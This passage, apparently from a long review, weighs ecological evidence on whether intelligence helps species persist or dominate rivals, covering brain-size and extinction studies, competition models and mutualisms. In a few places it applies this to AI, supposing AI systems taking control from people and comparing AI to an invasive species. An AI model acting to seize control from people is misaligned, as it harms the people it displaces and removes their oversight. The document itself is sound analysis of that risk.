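Klotz uses the horseshoe crab and other ancient lineages to question whether general intelligence is much of an advantage. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, while crocodilians have lasted roughly 250 million years, sharks over 400 million and cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, all without general intelligence. The comparison is uneven because sharks and cyanobacteria are large groups of species and *Homo sapiens* is a single species; primates as a group go back tens of millions of years. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias, since we notice the simple lineages that lasted and forget the many that died out. Still, these examples show that a lineage can last an extremely long time without general intelligence.

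Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and burrow or live in water. Mammals had modest brains when they survived the impact, and evolved larger ones only afterwards, as they moved into niches the dinosaurs had left empty. In the Permian–Triassic extinction, 252 million years ago, about 81% of marine species died out, and small generalists again did best. Across mass extinctions, the most consistent predictor of survival is how widespread a group is.

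This evidence is weaker than it looks. Klotz points out that intelligence isn't among the factors in the studies of survival, but a factor that researchers didn't test could still have mattered. No animal alive at the time had anything like human intelligence, so the pattern of survival can't show whether it would have helped. Klotz concedes that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but notes that none has yet had to.

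Klotz argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it, and calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took around 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only about 10,000 more to build nuclear weapons. They have since added the threat of engineered pandemics and possibly of AI. Klotz considers this danger inherent in general intelligence because the ability to change the world outpaces the ability to predict the results. With only one species as evidence, we can't tell whether that is a general rule or bad luck. Intelligence also isn't necessary to change a planet, since cyanobacteria oxygenated the atmosphere.

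Even if Klotz is right about all of this, persistence is different from dominance. Persistence depends largely on how a lineage copes with changes in climate, food and habitat over millions of years, and some threats to it, such as asteroid impacts, involve no rival. A contest for control can be over in a few decades. A species that wins every such contest could still die out soon afterwards, and one that loses most of them could outlast the winners. Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant now.

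The AI argument is about contests. If AI systems took control from people this century, people would still have lost, even if the systems did not last as long as the horseshoe crab has. Klotz's doubts about persistence also matter for AI because an unstable kind of intelligence could destroy both itself and others. Klotz thinks even an AI with the right goals would carry this danger, and sees it as a reason to ask whether anyone should build general intelligence at all.

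## Do larger-brained and more inventive animals spread more and die out less?

For centuries people have taken animals to places where their species had never lived, and many of those animals ended up in the wild. Each release is a rough test of whether a species can cope with unfamiliar food, predators and weather. Biologists have collected thousands of these cases and checked whether cleverer species were more likely to survive. They have also checked whether cleverness is related to which species died out and which are now in danger.

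Researchers can't test the intelligence of every species, so they use two stand-ins. The more common one is *relative brain size*, the size of a species' brain compared with what is typical for an animal of its body weight. The other is *behavioural innovation*, a count of published reports of a species eating a new food or getting food in a new way. Both describe what individual animals can do, not the knowledge that a group pools and passes down.

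### Which introduced species survive

Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, examined about 440 introductions of 66 mammal species. About 77% succeeded, meaning they led to a persistent population. Absolute brain size made no difference, but species with large brains for their body size succeeded more often, even after the researchers controlled for the number of animals released and the range of habitats each species could use.

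The effect is moderate. In the adjusted model, the log-odds of success rise by 1.94 (standard error 0.64) for each unit of relative brain size on a logarithmic scale. For an introduction with a 77% chance of success, a brain 20% larger than expected would raise the chance to about 80% if the logarithms are base 10, or 83% if they are natural.

Sol and colleagues were extending earlier work on birds, which had linked large brains and inventiveness to success first in New Zealand and then, in 2005, worldwide. *Smart Moves* (2011), by Amiel, Tingley and Shine, analysed 561 introductions of 72 reptile and amphibian species. In six of seven world regions, species with larger brains for their body size succeeded more often. However, in three of the six (Oceania, Indomalaysia and tropical Africa), the margin of error included no effect, and the Indomalaysian data included only one failed introduction.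 In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support a large brain, but they did not test this.

The largest of these studies, Wang and Liu's *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021), used innovation rather than brain size. It covered 247 bird species and 12,269 introduction records from 199 countries and regions, of which 9,899 were successes. More inventive species established themselves more often. In the fitted model, each extra unit of a species' innovation score adds about seven percentage points to its success rate. Inventing new techniques, such as a new way of reaching hidden food, seemed to matter more than accepting new foods.

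The number of birds released was the best predictor, slightly ahead of innovation. Its t-value (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) was 3.6, compared with 3.1 for innovation. Similarity between the new environment and the old one also helped. Brood size and the ability to live in many habitats had no clear effect once the model included the other factors.

Several studies found no benefit from a large brain:

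- Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species* reports an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species, in which relative brain size had no effect.
- Among parrots in the United States, *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found that the only significant predictor of a breeding population was the time since people first introduced the species.
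- *How to behave when marooned*, a review of research on island animals, lists a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict the ability to colonise islands.

These results make it unlikely that brain size has a strong effect everywhere, but they don't refute the larger studies. Seventeen species of fish are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and parrots and crows all have fairly large brains, so comparing them with one another leaves out most of the variation in brain size among birds.

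Island birds have larger brains on average than their mainland relatives, but the enlargement probably came after they reached the islands. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* found that the ancestors of species that colonized islands had brains no larger than the ancestors of species that stayed behind. This suggests that large-brained birds are not better colonists. Small-brained pigeons and rails are common island colonists, as are large-brained crows and parrots.

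### Why the number of founders matters so much

Biologists call the scale of an introduction *propagule pressure*, which includes the number of animals released each time and the number of separate releases. Sol and colleagues describe two ways a small new population can fail. It may shrink because the animals can't find enough food or escape local predators. Or a few chance deaths may wipe it out even if it is doing well on average.

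A simple model shows how much the number of animals released can affect whether an introduction succeeds. Suppose each animal has a 10% chance of founding a line of descendants that lasts, independently of the others. The introduction fails only if every line dies out, so with *n* animals the probability of failure is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 59% for five animals and about 0.5% for fifty. If a cleverer species has a 20% chance per animal, a release of five fails 33% of the time rather than 59%. Releasing ten animals of the less clever species works almost as well, with a 35% chance of failure. Real animals don't succeed or fail independently, since one hard winter can kill them all, so the model exaggerates the safety of large groups.

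People decided how many animals to release in these cases, so the number of founders is hardly a trait of the animal. The place matters too. In *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, Moulton and Cropper (2014) found that the pattern of success and failure among perching birds introduced in the nineteenth century differed significantly between New Zealand, Australia and the United States. Anyone predicting a particular flock's fate would want to know its size and destination at least as much as the species' cleverness.

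### Extinctions before modern times

If large brains help animals settle in new places, they might also help them survive when their habitat changes. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate changed rapidly and human hunters spread. Brains don't fossilise, so the researchers measured the volume of the space inside the skull.

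Their estimate of the difference depends heavily on how they account for relatedness among species. When they fitted a single line to all species, the living ones had brains 83% larger than extinct species of the same body size. Allowing for differences between the major orders of mammals cut this to 53%, and a full correction for ancestry cut it to 14%. The correction matters because related species share many traits besides brain size. Ten ground sloth species might all have died out because they were slow, so their extinctions are not ten independent pieces of evidence that small brains raise the risk of extinction.

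The 14% figure is therefore the safest, though the least striking. Body mass also predicted extinction much better than brain size did. Body mass and ancestry together accounted for about 81% of the variation in which species died out, and adding brain size raised this to 84%. Many of the small-brained groups lived in South America and Australia, where extinctions were most severe and the animals had never met human hunters. Dembitzer and colleagues think small brains made these animals more vulnerable, but the effect of brain size is hard to separate from the effect of living there.

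Older fossils show a similar pattern. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes the biologist Eric Abelson's study of extinctions among 224 carnivore species from 40 million to 12,000 years ago. Species with larger brains relative to body size were much less likely to die out in any given period. Among the largest tenth of species by body size, however, even doubling brain size made little difference.

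### Living birds and living mammals

The pattern seems to continue today among birds. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, a 2007 study, used adult death rates from more than 300 populations of 220 species. Birds with relatively larger brains were more likely to survive in the wild, according to Scientific American's *Being Bird-Brained Is Not So Bad*.

McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* describes a much larger study, published in 2020. The researchers compared more than 3,800 reports of new feeding behaviour with the extinction risk of more than 8,600 bird species, as ranked by the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List. Inventive species were at lower risk, and their populations were more likely to be stable or growing. But the benefit appeared only against habitat destruction, not against overhunting or invasive species.

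Among living mammals, by contrast, Abelson's *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016) found that species with larger relative brain size were at greater risk of extinction, especially if their bodies were small. The study covered several hundred species but did not establish cause and effect, according to Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows*.

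In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) examined how a large brain could be a disadvantage, using data on 474 species. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. Across the whole sample, brain size had no direct effect on extinction risk. But species with larger brains had longer pregnancies and weaned their young later, and both traits were associated with higher risk. Among primates, there was also a direct link between larger brains and higher risk.

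This result held for the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit. The researchers found no clear effect of any trait among species that faced only habitat loss, but this group had only 40 species, 11 of them officially classified as threatened. So the mammal evidence is mostly about animals that people kill or capture.

*Assessing patterns of extinction risk amongst mammal species in Nigeria* (Asanbe, 2026), the most recent study, is consistent with the 2016 pattern. It tested five traits, including body mass and range size, against nine kinds of threat. Brain mass was the most consistent predictor of higher risk, and its effect was strongest for climate change. However, the study covers only one country, and Nigeria's large-brained mammals are often primates and carnivores, which may be at risk for other reasons.

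### What a large brain costs

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its energy, according to figures cited by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues. Most animals would have to get that energy by eating more or by using less for something else, such as growth or offspring. The same paper describes an experiment in which biologists bred guppies for larger or smaller brains, and the large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring. The experiment is useful because the biologists changed brain size themselves, whereas in comparisons between wild species, other differences could always explain the result.

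The energy demands of a large brain are hardest to meet early in life. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* that a young animal has to fuel its brain before practice and learning have made it very useful, and can't safely cut the brain's energy supply when food runs short. A young monkey feeding itself would spend years using more energy than it took in. Large brains therefore depend on parents who feed their young for a long time, and a mother who is still feeding one infant usually can't raise many others.

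Land mammals with larger brains also generally live at lower densities, according to a study of 656 species described in the British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest*. For example, the Barbary macaque and the siamang, a kind of gibbon, both weigh about 11 kg and have similar diets. But the macaque, with a 95 g brain, lives at about 36 animals per square kilometre, while the siamang, with a 123 g brain, lives at about 14. The trend was strong in primates and meat-eaters but less clear in rodents and marsupials.

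Low population density raises the risk of extinction, so a large brain tends to put a species at a disadvantage on one of the structural conditions, numbers and growth. Manuela González-Suárez, who led the study, names humans as an exception because farming lets people live far more densely than their brain size would otherwise allow. But farming came late in human history, so a large brain alone was not enough to escape the limit.

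### Why the results for mammals seem to conflict

A large brain can help an animal avoid danger, but slow reproduction makes it harder for the species to replace the animals that die anyway. Which effect is larger depends on the danger. In a hypothetical example, a small-brained species breeds quickly and a large-brained species breeds slowly. A new predator kills many of the small-brained animals, while most of the large-brained ones learn to avoid it. Hunters with guns kill the same number of both, and the large-brained species takes longer to recover because it breeds more slowly.

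| Per 100 animals in a year (invented figures) | Small-brained species | Large-brained species |
|---|---|---|
| Most births possible | 100 | 25 |
| Ordinary deaths | 50 | 10 |
| Extra deaths from the new predator | 60 | 10 |
| Change in numbers with the predator | −10 | +5 |
| Extra deaths from hunters | 20 | 20 |
| Change in numbers with the hunters | +30 | −5 |

The large-brained species survives the predator and the small-brained one doesn't, but the reverse happens with the hunters, even though neither species has changed. Abelson gives roughly this explanation for the difference between his two studies. He says large brains were an advantage for most of the past 40 million years, and then people changed what kills animals. ScienceAlert quotes him as saying there is "no cognitive solution" for mammals whose forest is being bulldozed.

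This explanation is plausible, but it has two problems. The first is that human hunters were already spreading during the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, so slow breeders should have suffered then too. Perhaps large-brained animals could learn to avoid people with spears but can't avoid people with rifles and snares. The earlier extinctions may also have removed many of the most vulnerable small-brained species, leaving few to appear on today's lists. There is little direct evidence for either idea.

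The second problem is that inventive birds do cope better with habitat destruction, a threat that Abelson considers beyond any cognitive solution. This may be partly because birds can fly to another wood. Birds may also get much of the benefit of a large brain without the reduced fertility that makes it dangerous for mammals. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that in species whose chicks hatch helpless, a larger brain doesn't go with fewer offspring, because the mother has help feeding them.

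These results best fit the last of the four meanings of "predict", that the effect of cognition depends on other factors. A weak positive correlation might still hold across all animals and periods, but it would be a poor guide to any particular case.

### How well brain size measures intelligence

All the studies that use brain size assume that an animal with a relatively larger brain is cleverer. Wang and Liu checked this for 144 of the introduced bird species and found no correlation between brain size and recorded innovations. The coefficient was −0.046, so brain size accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in inventiveness. This is partly why they used innovation in their own analysis.

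Overington, Morand-Ferron and colleagues (2009), however, reported in *Technical innovations drive the relationship between innovativeness and residual brain size* that larger-brained birds are more inventive, and that new techniques account for the link more than new foods do. The two results may differ because Wang and Liu looked only at species that people had introduced, which are not a random sample of birds. Even if the link is real, it is too weak to show up in a sample of 144 species.

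Besides thinking, brains also process sights, sounds and smells, and control movement. Van Schaik and colleagues mention fish with an electric sense, whose brain size correlates with the amount of sensory information they handle. They also cite evidence that relative brain size correlates with learning ability and self-control, so it has some value as a measure of cognition. But a large-brained lizard may survive in a new country because it sees better rather than because it thinks better. Amiel and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

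Counting innovations avoids some of these difficulties, but a bird only gets credit for a new behaviour if someone sees it and publishes a report. The database has no recorded innovations for 7,397 of its 8,645 species, many of which probably live where there are few birdwatchers. Many people will see a species that has settled in British or American cities, so success could raise its innovation score, just as inventiveness could help it succeed. The Red List comparison adjusted for the number of scientific papers on each species, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

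### Settling in a place is different from controlling it

Even if these studies measured intelligence perfectly, they would not show that humans dominate other animals because they are smarter. Sol and colleagues counted an introduction as a success if the population persisted. By this measure, a few hundred deer that coexist with other species on an island count the same as a species that takes over the island and displaces or eliminates the others.

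Research on extinction has a similar limit, because it measures whether a species persists, not whether it dominates others. In many modern cases the threat also comes from people, and two species of monkey differ much less in brain size from each other than either does from the people cutting down the forest.

A direct test would take pairs of species that compete for the same food or territory and check how often the one with the larger brain wins. Dembitzer and colleagues mention one possible case. Some researchers think dingoes outcompeted the thylacine and the Tasmanian devil on the Australian mainland partly because dingoes have larger brains. But people brought the dingo to Australia, and it differs from both marsupials in many ways besides its brain.

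## When a stronger competitor displaces a weaker one and when both persist

In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist G. F. Gause had species of *Paramecium* compete directly for food, and he described the experiments in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). *Paramecium* are single-celled organisms with no brain, so his results show how one species can eliminate another without any cognitive advantage.

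Gause put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 of the larger *Paramecium caudatum* in a small tube of salt solution, with bacteria as their only food. He replaced the liquid and the bacteria every day to keep the supply constant. Each species did well alone. When they shared a tube, both multiplied at first, and *P. caudatum* grew slightly faster than it did alone. After five to eight days, depending on the medium, the two species were eating all the available food. From then on, each could grow only if the other declined, and *P. aurelia* gradually replaced *P. caudatum* entirely.

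Gause attributed *P. aurelia*'s victory mainly to its faster multiplication. Each day he took out a tenth of the culture to count the animals, and the survivors multiplied to replace those he had removed. With plenty of food, *P. aurelia* could grow at a rate of 1.12 per day and *P. caudatum* at only 0.79, so *P. aurelia*'s share of the culture rose slightly each time.

Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one competitor disappears because another uses the same limiting resource more effectively. It doesn't happen to every pair of competitors. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook summary of the experiments, shows that *P. caudatum* survived alongside a third species, *Paramecium bursaria*. *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

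Which species was stronger could also change from one tube to another. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that *P. aurelia* tolerated waste products better, but that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster in cultures without a particular bacterium whose waste slowed *P. caudatum* down. The advantage therefore depended on whether fast eating or resistance to waste mattered more.

### The equations behind exclusion

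Gause analysed these contests with a pair of equations now named after the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. In modern notation they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each species, t is time, and dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which the numbers change.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates per individual when both species are so rare that nothing holds them back.
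- α₁₁ and α₂₂ measure self-limitation, or how much each individual slows the growth of its own species.
- α₁₂ measures how much each individual of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, and α₂₁ how much each individual of species 1 slows the growth of species 2.

The part in brackets is the fraction of the maximum growth rate still possible. It is close to 1 when there are few animals and reaches 0 when there is no room for more.

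*On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms* (Song, Barabás and Saavedra, 2019) determines whether both species can persist by checking whether each can recover from being rare. Suppose species 2 is alone and its population has stopped growing. The bracket in its growth equation must then be 0, so N₂ = 1/α₂₂. If a few individuals of species 1 arrive, their population grows at a per-capita rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂/α₂₂), which is positive only if α₁₂ is smaller than α₂₂. Swapping the two species gives the second condition for both to persist, that α₂₁ must be smaller than α₁₁.

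Both species therefore persist if each limits its own growth more than it limits the other's. A species that becomes common then slows its own growth before it can exclude the rare one. If only one of the two inequalities holds, one species excludes the other. If neither holds, the species that starts with a large enough lead excludes the other.

Starting numbers affect the final outcome only if both inequalities fail. A superior competitor that arrives as a handful of individuals can replace an established population of millions if it survives its first few generations. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ don't appear in the inequalities, but they mattered in Gause's tubes because he kept removing animals, which favored the species that could replace its losses faster.

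### Overlap and advantage

In *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, the ecologist Peter Chesson restates the condition with two quantities that are easier to interpret. The first is niche overlap, written ρ (rho), which runs from 0 for species that live off entirely different things to 1 for species that use the same things in the same proportions. The second is competitive ability, written κ (kappa), which Chesson calls average fitness. In terms of the earlier symbols:

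ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

Multiplying the two gives α₂₁/α₁₁, the harm that species 1 does to species 2 relative to the harm it does to itself. This has to be below 1 for species 2 to survive. The same reasoning applies the other way round, so both species persist when

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

In Chesson's model, competitive ability rises with the amount of food a species can gather and falls with the amount it needs to stay alive. A species that gathers every kind of food 20% faster but also needs 20% more of it gains no advantage. Since brains use a lot of energy, a smarter forager may compete no better than a less smart one that needs less food.

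If two species overlap completely, even a tiny advantage is enough for one to exclude the other. Gause's *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* probably overlapped almost completely. If we treat his daily removals as a steady loss, their growth rates imply that *P. aurelia* could maintain its numbers until about 91% of the room for growth was taken and *P. caudatum* until about 87%, an advantage of less than 5% for *P. aurelia*.

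With less overlap, a much larger advantage may not be enough. Suppose species 1 is the stronger competitor by a factor of 1.5, overlap is 0.6, and both self-limitation terms equal 1, so that we can measure each species as a share of what it would reach alone. Species 1's effect on species 2 is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and species 2's effect on species 1 is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. Both are below 1, so both species persist. Their numbers settle where both brackets equal 0:

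N₁ + 0.4N₂ = 1

0.9N₁ + N₂ = 1

The solution is N₁ ≈ 0.94 and N₂ ≈ 0.16. If overlap rises to 0.8 and the advantage stays at 1.5, the stronger species' effect on the weaker becomes 1.2, and the weaker species disappears.

| Overlap (advantage fixed at 1.5) | Effect on the weaker species | Effect on the stronger species | Weaker species, as a share of its numbers alone | Stronger species, as a share of its numbers alone |
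|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 73% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 48% | 87% |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 16% | 94% |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |

The weaker species can therefore survive or be eliminated under the same advantage, depending on whether the overlap is below or above two-thirds, so the size of the lead alone doesn't tell us which will happen. But the size still matters, because a species that is ten times as strong excludes its rival at any overlap above 0.1. With a lead that large, the rival survives only if the two barely compete.

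At an overlap of 0.6 in the table, the two species coexist in the ecologist's sense, but the weaker one has 84% fewer individuals than it would have alone, which is displacement as defined here. A population that small is also easier for a drought or an epidemic to wipe out, a risk the equations don't include.

There is some evidence that niche overlap matters more than competitive advantage. Buche (2022), in *Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence*, pooled studies of many kinds of organisms and found that differences in niche, rather than in competitive ability, explained which communities were predicted to coexist. But these predictions come from models like Chesson's, not from observations of which species survived.

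### What invaders do to native species

If competitive exclusion were common outside the laboratory, we would expect to find fewer species living side by side than we do. Simha (2022) argues that the competitive exclusion principle has led ecologists to focus on what drives competitors out, even though strikingly many competitors coexist in nature.

Gause had already suggested that competitors can both persist in nature partly because a lake or forest contains many niches, whereas a test tube contains only one. A species that loses in one niche may win in another. He mentioned several species of tern that live in the same community but occupy somewhat different niches.

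*Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, a review of the research, reports that invasive species that eat native species are far more likely to eliminate them than those that compete with them. It also reports that invasive species overall contributed to 261 of 782 recorded animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. They are the most frequently listed cause for both groups, ahead of hunting and farming.

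The biologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reached the same conclusion from vertebrate extinctions linked to invaders, according to The New York Times (2008). Introduced predators such as foxes, cats and rats caused four-fifths of these extinctions, and Sax and Gaines found little sign that competition caused any. People released another predator, the Nile perch, in Lake Victoria in 1954 as a source of food, and it preyed heavily on the native fish. Sax explains that "if you can eat something, you can eat it everywhere it lives." A competitor, by contrast, usually has the advantage in only some of the places where its rival lives.

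These figures are shares of known extinctions, so they don't give the probability that a particular invader will eliminate a particular native species. They may also understate the role of competition because it works slowly. A population of a million that shrinks by 3% a year takes about 450 years to disappear. Most recorded introductions are more recent than that, so a native species that is losing to a competitor today could still go extinct.

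Extinction counts also leave out lesser harms. *Harms of introduced large herbivores outweigh benefits to native biodiversity*, a study of animals such as wild boars and goats, recorded 679 strong negative effects on island species. Predation caused only nine of them, which is unsurprising because these animals eat mostly plants. The rest show that an invader can seriously harm other species without preying on them.

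Whether a weaker competitor persists depends a great deal on where it lives. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* reports that islands make up 6.7% of the Earth's land but account for about 70% of documented extinctions since 1500. Islands also hold more than 20% of the world's biodiversity. If that means a fifth of all species, an island species has been about nine times as likely to die out as a continental one. Invaders caused only some of these extinctions, since people also hunted island animals and cleared their habitat. But island species often have little experience of predatory mammals, and they have nowhere to retreat to, whereas a continental species that loses one valley may survive in another.

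Bengio and colleagues compare AI to an invasive species. If the relationship is purely competitive, the comparison suggests that AI is more likely to displace people than to eliminate them. The comparison is more alarming if people, like an island species, have no refuge from the invader.

### What the equations leave out

The Lotka–Volterra equations treat the α values as fixed, but Gause's measurements show they can change. In an experiment with two yeast species, one limited the other's growth about three times as strongly as the other limited its own. When Gause let in some oxygen, the ratio fell to 1.25 because both species produced less of the alcohol that was limiting their growth. In the *Paramecium* tubes, the values changed during a single experiment as the food ran low.

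Song and colleagues show that in more detailed models, where species compete for specific resources, a change in either overlap or advantage almost always alters the other. Holding the advantage at 1.5 while raising the overlap helps show what each does, but a real species could seldom change its diet and keep exactly the same advantage. Evolution can also alter both over generations. Pastore, Barabás and colleagues point out in *The evolution of niche overlap and competitive differences* that natural selection acts on the traits that determine both, so competition itself can change whether two species can coexist.

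The model also leaves out learning. A real animal that keeps losing one kind of food can sometimes switch to another within its lifetime, and a human group can switch within a season by copying its neighbours.

The equations describe what happens when each side only feeds and breeds. For encounters involving people, their most important omission is deliberate action. In the equations, the stronger species never hunts down its rival's last survivors or sets aside a reserve for them, and the weaker one never sabotages, bargains or finds allies. Mountain gorillas have recovered because people chose to protect them, which no value of ρ would predict. An intelligent competitor could also attack a rival it barely overlaps with because that rival might become a threat.

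### A competitor that widens its niche

Someone who thinks intelligence brings dominance could accept all this and reply that the more intelligent competitor partly controls the overlap. A species that can learn to use new resources may start using its rival's, increasing the overlap past the point where both can persist.

Applying Chesson's formulas to an invented example can test this reply. Suppose the weaker species lives on foods A, B, C and D, and the stronger one on C, D, E and F. All the foods are equally valuable, and both species gather them equally fast. When its four foods are plentiful, each species can take in 4 units, but the weaker needs 2 to maintain its numbers and the stronger only 1. The formulas give an overlap of 0.5 and an advantage of 1.5 for the stronger species. That species then finds a way to change its diet without becoming less efficient.

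| What the stronger species does | Overlap | Advantage | Weaker species, as a share of its numbers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old diet | 0.50 | 1.50 | 33% |
| Gives up C and D for new foods, G and H | 0 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Keeps its old diet and adds G and H | 0.41 | 2.04 | 20% |
| Keeps its old diet and adds A and B | 0.82 | 2.04 | 0% |

If the stronger species adds the rest of its rival's diet, the rival disappears, as predicted in the reply. If it instead adds G and H, which the weaker species never ate, their diets overlap less, but the weaker species still loses ground. The extra food supports a larger population of the stronger species, which then eats more of C and D. Here, the stronger species' ingenuity helps the weaker one only if the stronger one stops eating the foods they share.

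The example makes widening a niche look easier than it usually is, because the stronger species gives up nothing to eat the new foods. Most species face trade-offs. For example, a plant that competes well once it is established may be slow to spread, which lets weaker but faster-spreading plants survive in the gaps. *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions* (Catford, Bode and Tilman, 2018) models an invader that escapes this trade-off. People can make that possible by introducing a plant repeatedly, in large quantities and away from its natural enemies. The invader can then fill the gaps without being good at spreading, and competition alone could drive native species extinct.

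In that case, the plant escapes the trade-off only because people carry it. A species that could invent its own ways around such limits, such as building boats or storing food, might not need that help. Whether it eliminated its competitors would then depend on how easily it could keep taking their resources.

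## Mutualism, parasitism and domestication

In a mutualism, each species benefits from the other, so a stronger species that eliminated its partner would lose that benefit. Bronstein, Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics and the Conservation of Mutualisms*, describe these relationships as markets, in which each species trades something it can get easily for something it can't. Plants, for example, give nectar to animals that carry their pollen. Being useful in this way can protect a weaker species from a stronger one, but how well depends on whether the stronger one can get the same benefit elsewhere.

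### Bees, wolves and honeyguides

Brennan-Marquez, whose base-rate argument rests partly on mutualisms, imagines bees in 10,000 BC worrying about the growing power of humans. The bees would have overestimated the danger, because people turned out to need them. Beekeepers get honey and pollination from honeybees and give them hives, transport and treatment for disease. About three-quarters of the world's main food crops depend at least partly on animal pollinators. People can pollinate by hand, as some fruit growers in Sichuan do, but this takes a lot of labour. A beekeeper who cheats by taking too much honey may also lose the colony over the winter.

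This protection mainly covers bees that people know they use. The number of managed hives worldwide has risen since the 1960s. Wild bees pollinate crops too, but nobody owns them or loses a hive when they decline. The rusty patched bumblebee, for example, has disappeared from most of its former range in North America.

Brennan-Marquez also cites gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves walk through their herds. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and supposedly keep other predators away. Venkataraman, Kerby and colleagues (2015), in *Solitary Ethiopian wolves increase predation success on rodents when among grazing gelada*, found a benefit for the wolves but detected none for the geladas, so this may not be a mutualism. Wolves caught a rodent in 16 of 24 attempts (67%) when among geladas and in 15 of 61 (25%) when alone. They didn't clearly catch more rodents per hour, so they may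 mainly have saved effort. The researchers probably watched no more than ten wolves.

Young geladas seem to be safe around wolves because a wolf that attacks one risks being mobbed and loses the chance to hunt rodents in the herd. Their safety doesn't come from being hard to replace, since wolves can hunt rodents without them. In more than eight years, the team recorded one attempt by a wolf to take a young gelada. Dozens of geladas mobbed the wolf, which dropped the animal unharmed and ran off. Domestic dogs, which hunt geladas in packs, killed three in ten encounters. The geladas' intelligence was the same in both cases, but the dogs hunted differently.

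The greater honeyguide, a wax-eating African bird, has a clearer partnership with people. *To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) describes this partnership among Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique. The bird knows where wild bees nest, and the hunters have smoke to subdue the bees and axes to open the tree. A hunter calls "brrr-hmm", and a honeyguide answers with a chatter and flies ahead to a nest. The hunter takes the honey and leaves wax for the bird. The birds are two to three times as likely to respond to the local hunters' signal as to other sounds, according to National Geographic.

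Some hunters elsewhere in Africa cheat by withholding the wax, hoping that a hungry bird will show them more nests. Several cultures hold that the bird takes revenge by leading the cheat to a dangerous animal. In 2018, honeyguides led Lloyd-Jones and colleagues to something other than bees on 4 of 108 occasions: three snakes and a dead galago, a small primate. But this was no more common where hunters had recently failed to reward birds. The sample was small, but a bird seeking revenge would also have to recognise the hunter and meet him again, which is unlikely over such a large area. The researchers think the birds misremembered where the food was.

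Hunters' beliefs about the birds may still protect the birds' reward. All 21 Yao hunters the team asked said they left wax to encourage the birds to keep guiding them and to warn them of dangerous animals.

Other honeyguides can also cheat by eating the wax without guiding anyone. For *When wax wanes*, Lloyd-Jones, St Clair and colleagues (2022) set up cameras at 26 piles of wax and identified nine other species that eat it, including baboons and honey badgers. These competitors probably help the partnership, because they leave little wax for latecomers and the bird that guided tends to arrive early.

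People in many places now need honeyguides less. The Conversation's *Why it's crucial to safeguard the ancient practice of finding wild honey* attributes this partly to beekeeping and easier access to other sugar. The partnership remains strong in Mozambique's Niassa reserve, probably because people there keep few bees, according to Mongabay's *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (2025). *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice was common there, but mainly as recreation for boys who herd cattle. Without human partners, a honeyguide loses an easy source of wax, but it also eats insects and has always found its own food, so the two species can go on coexisting.

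### How mutualisms break down

*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways a mutualism can end: the partners can become antagonists, one can switch to a new partner, or one can learn or evolve to do without the other. In 2006, the biologists Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms compared evolutionary family trees and concluded that mutualists seldom seem to turn into parasites and appear to return to independence more often.

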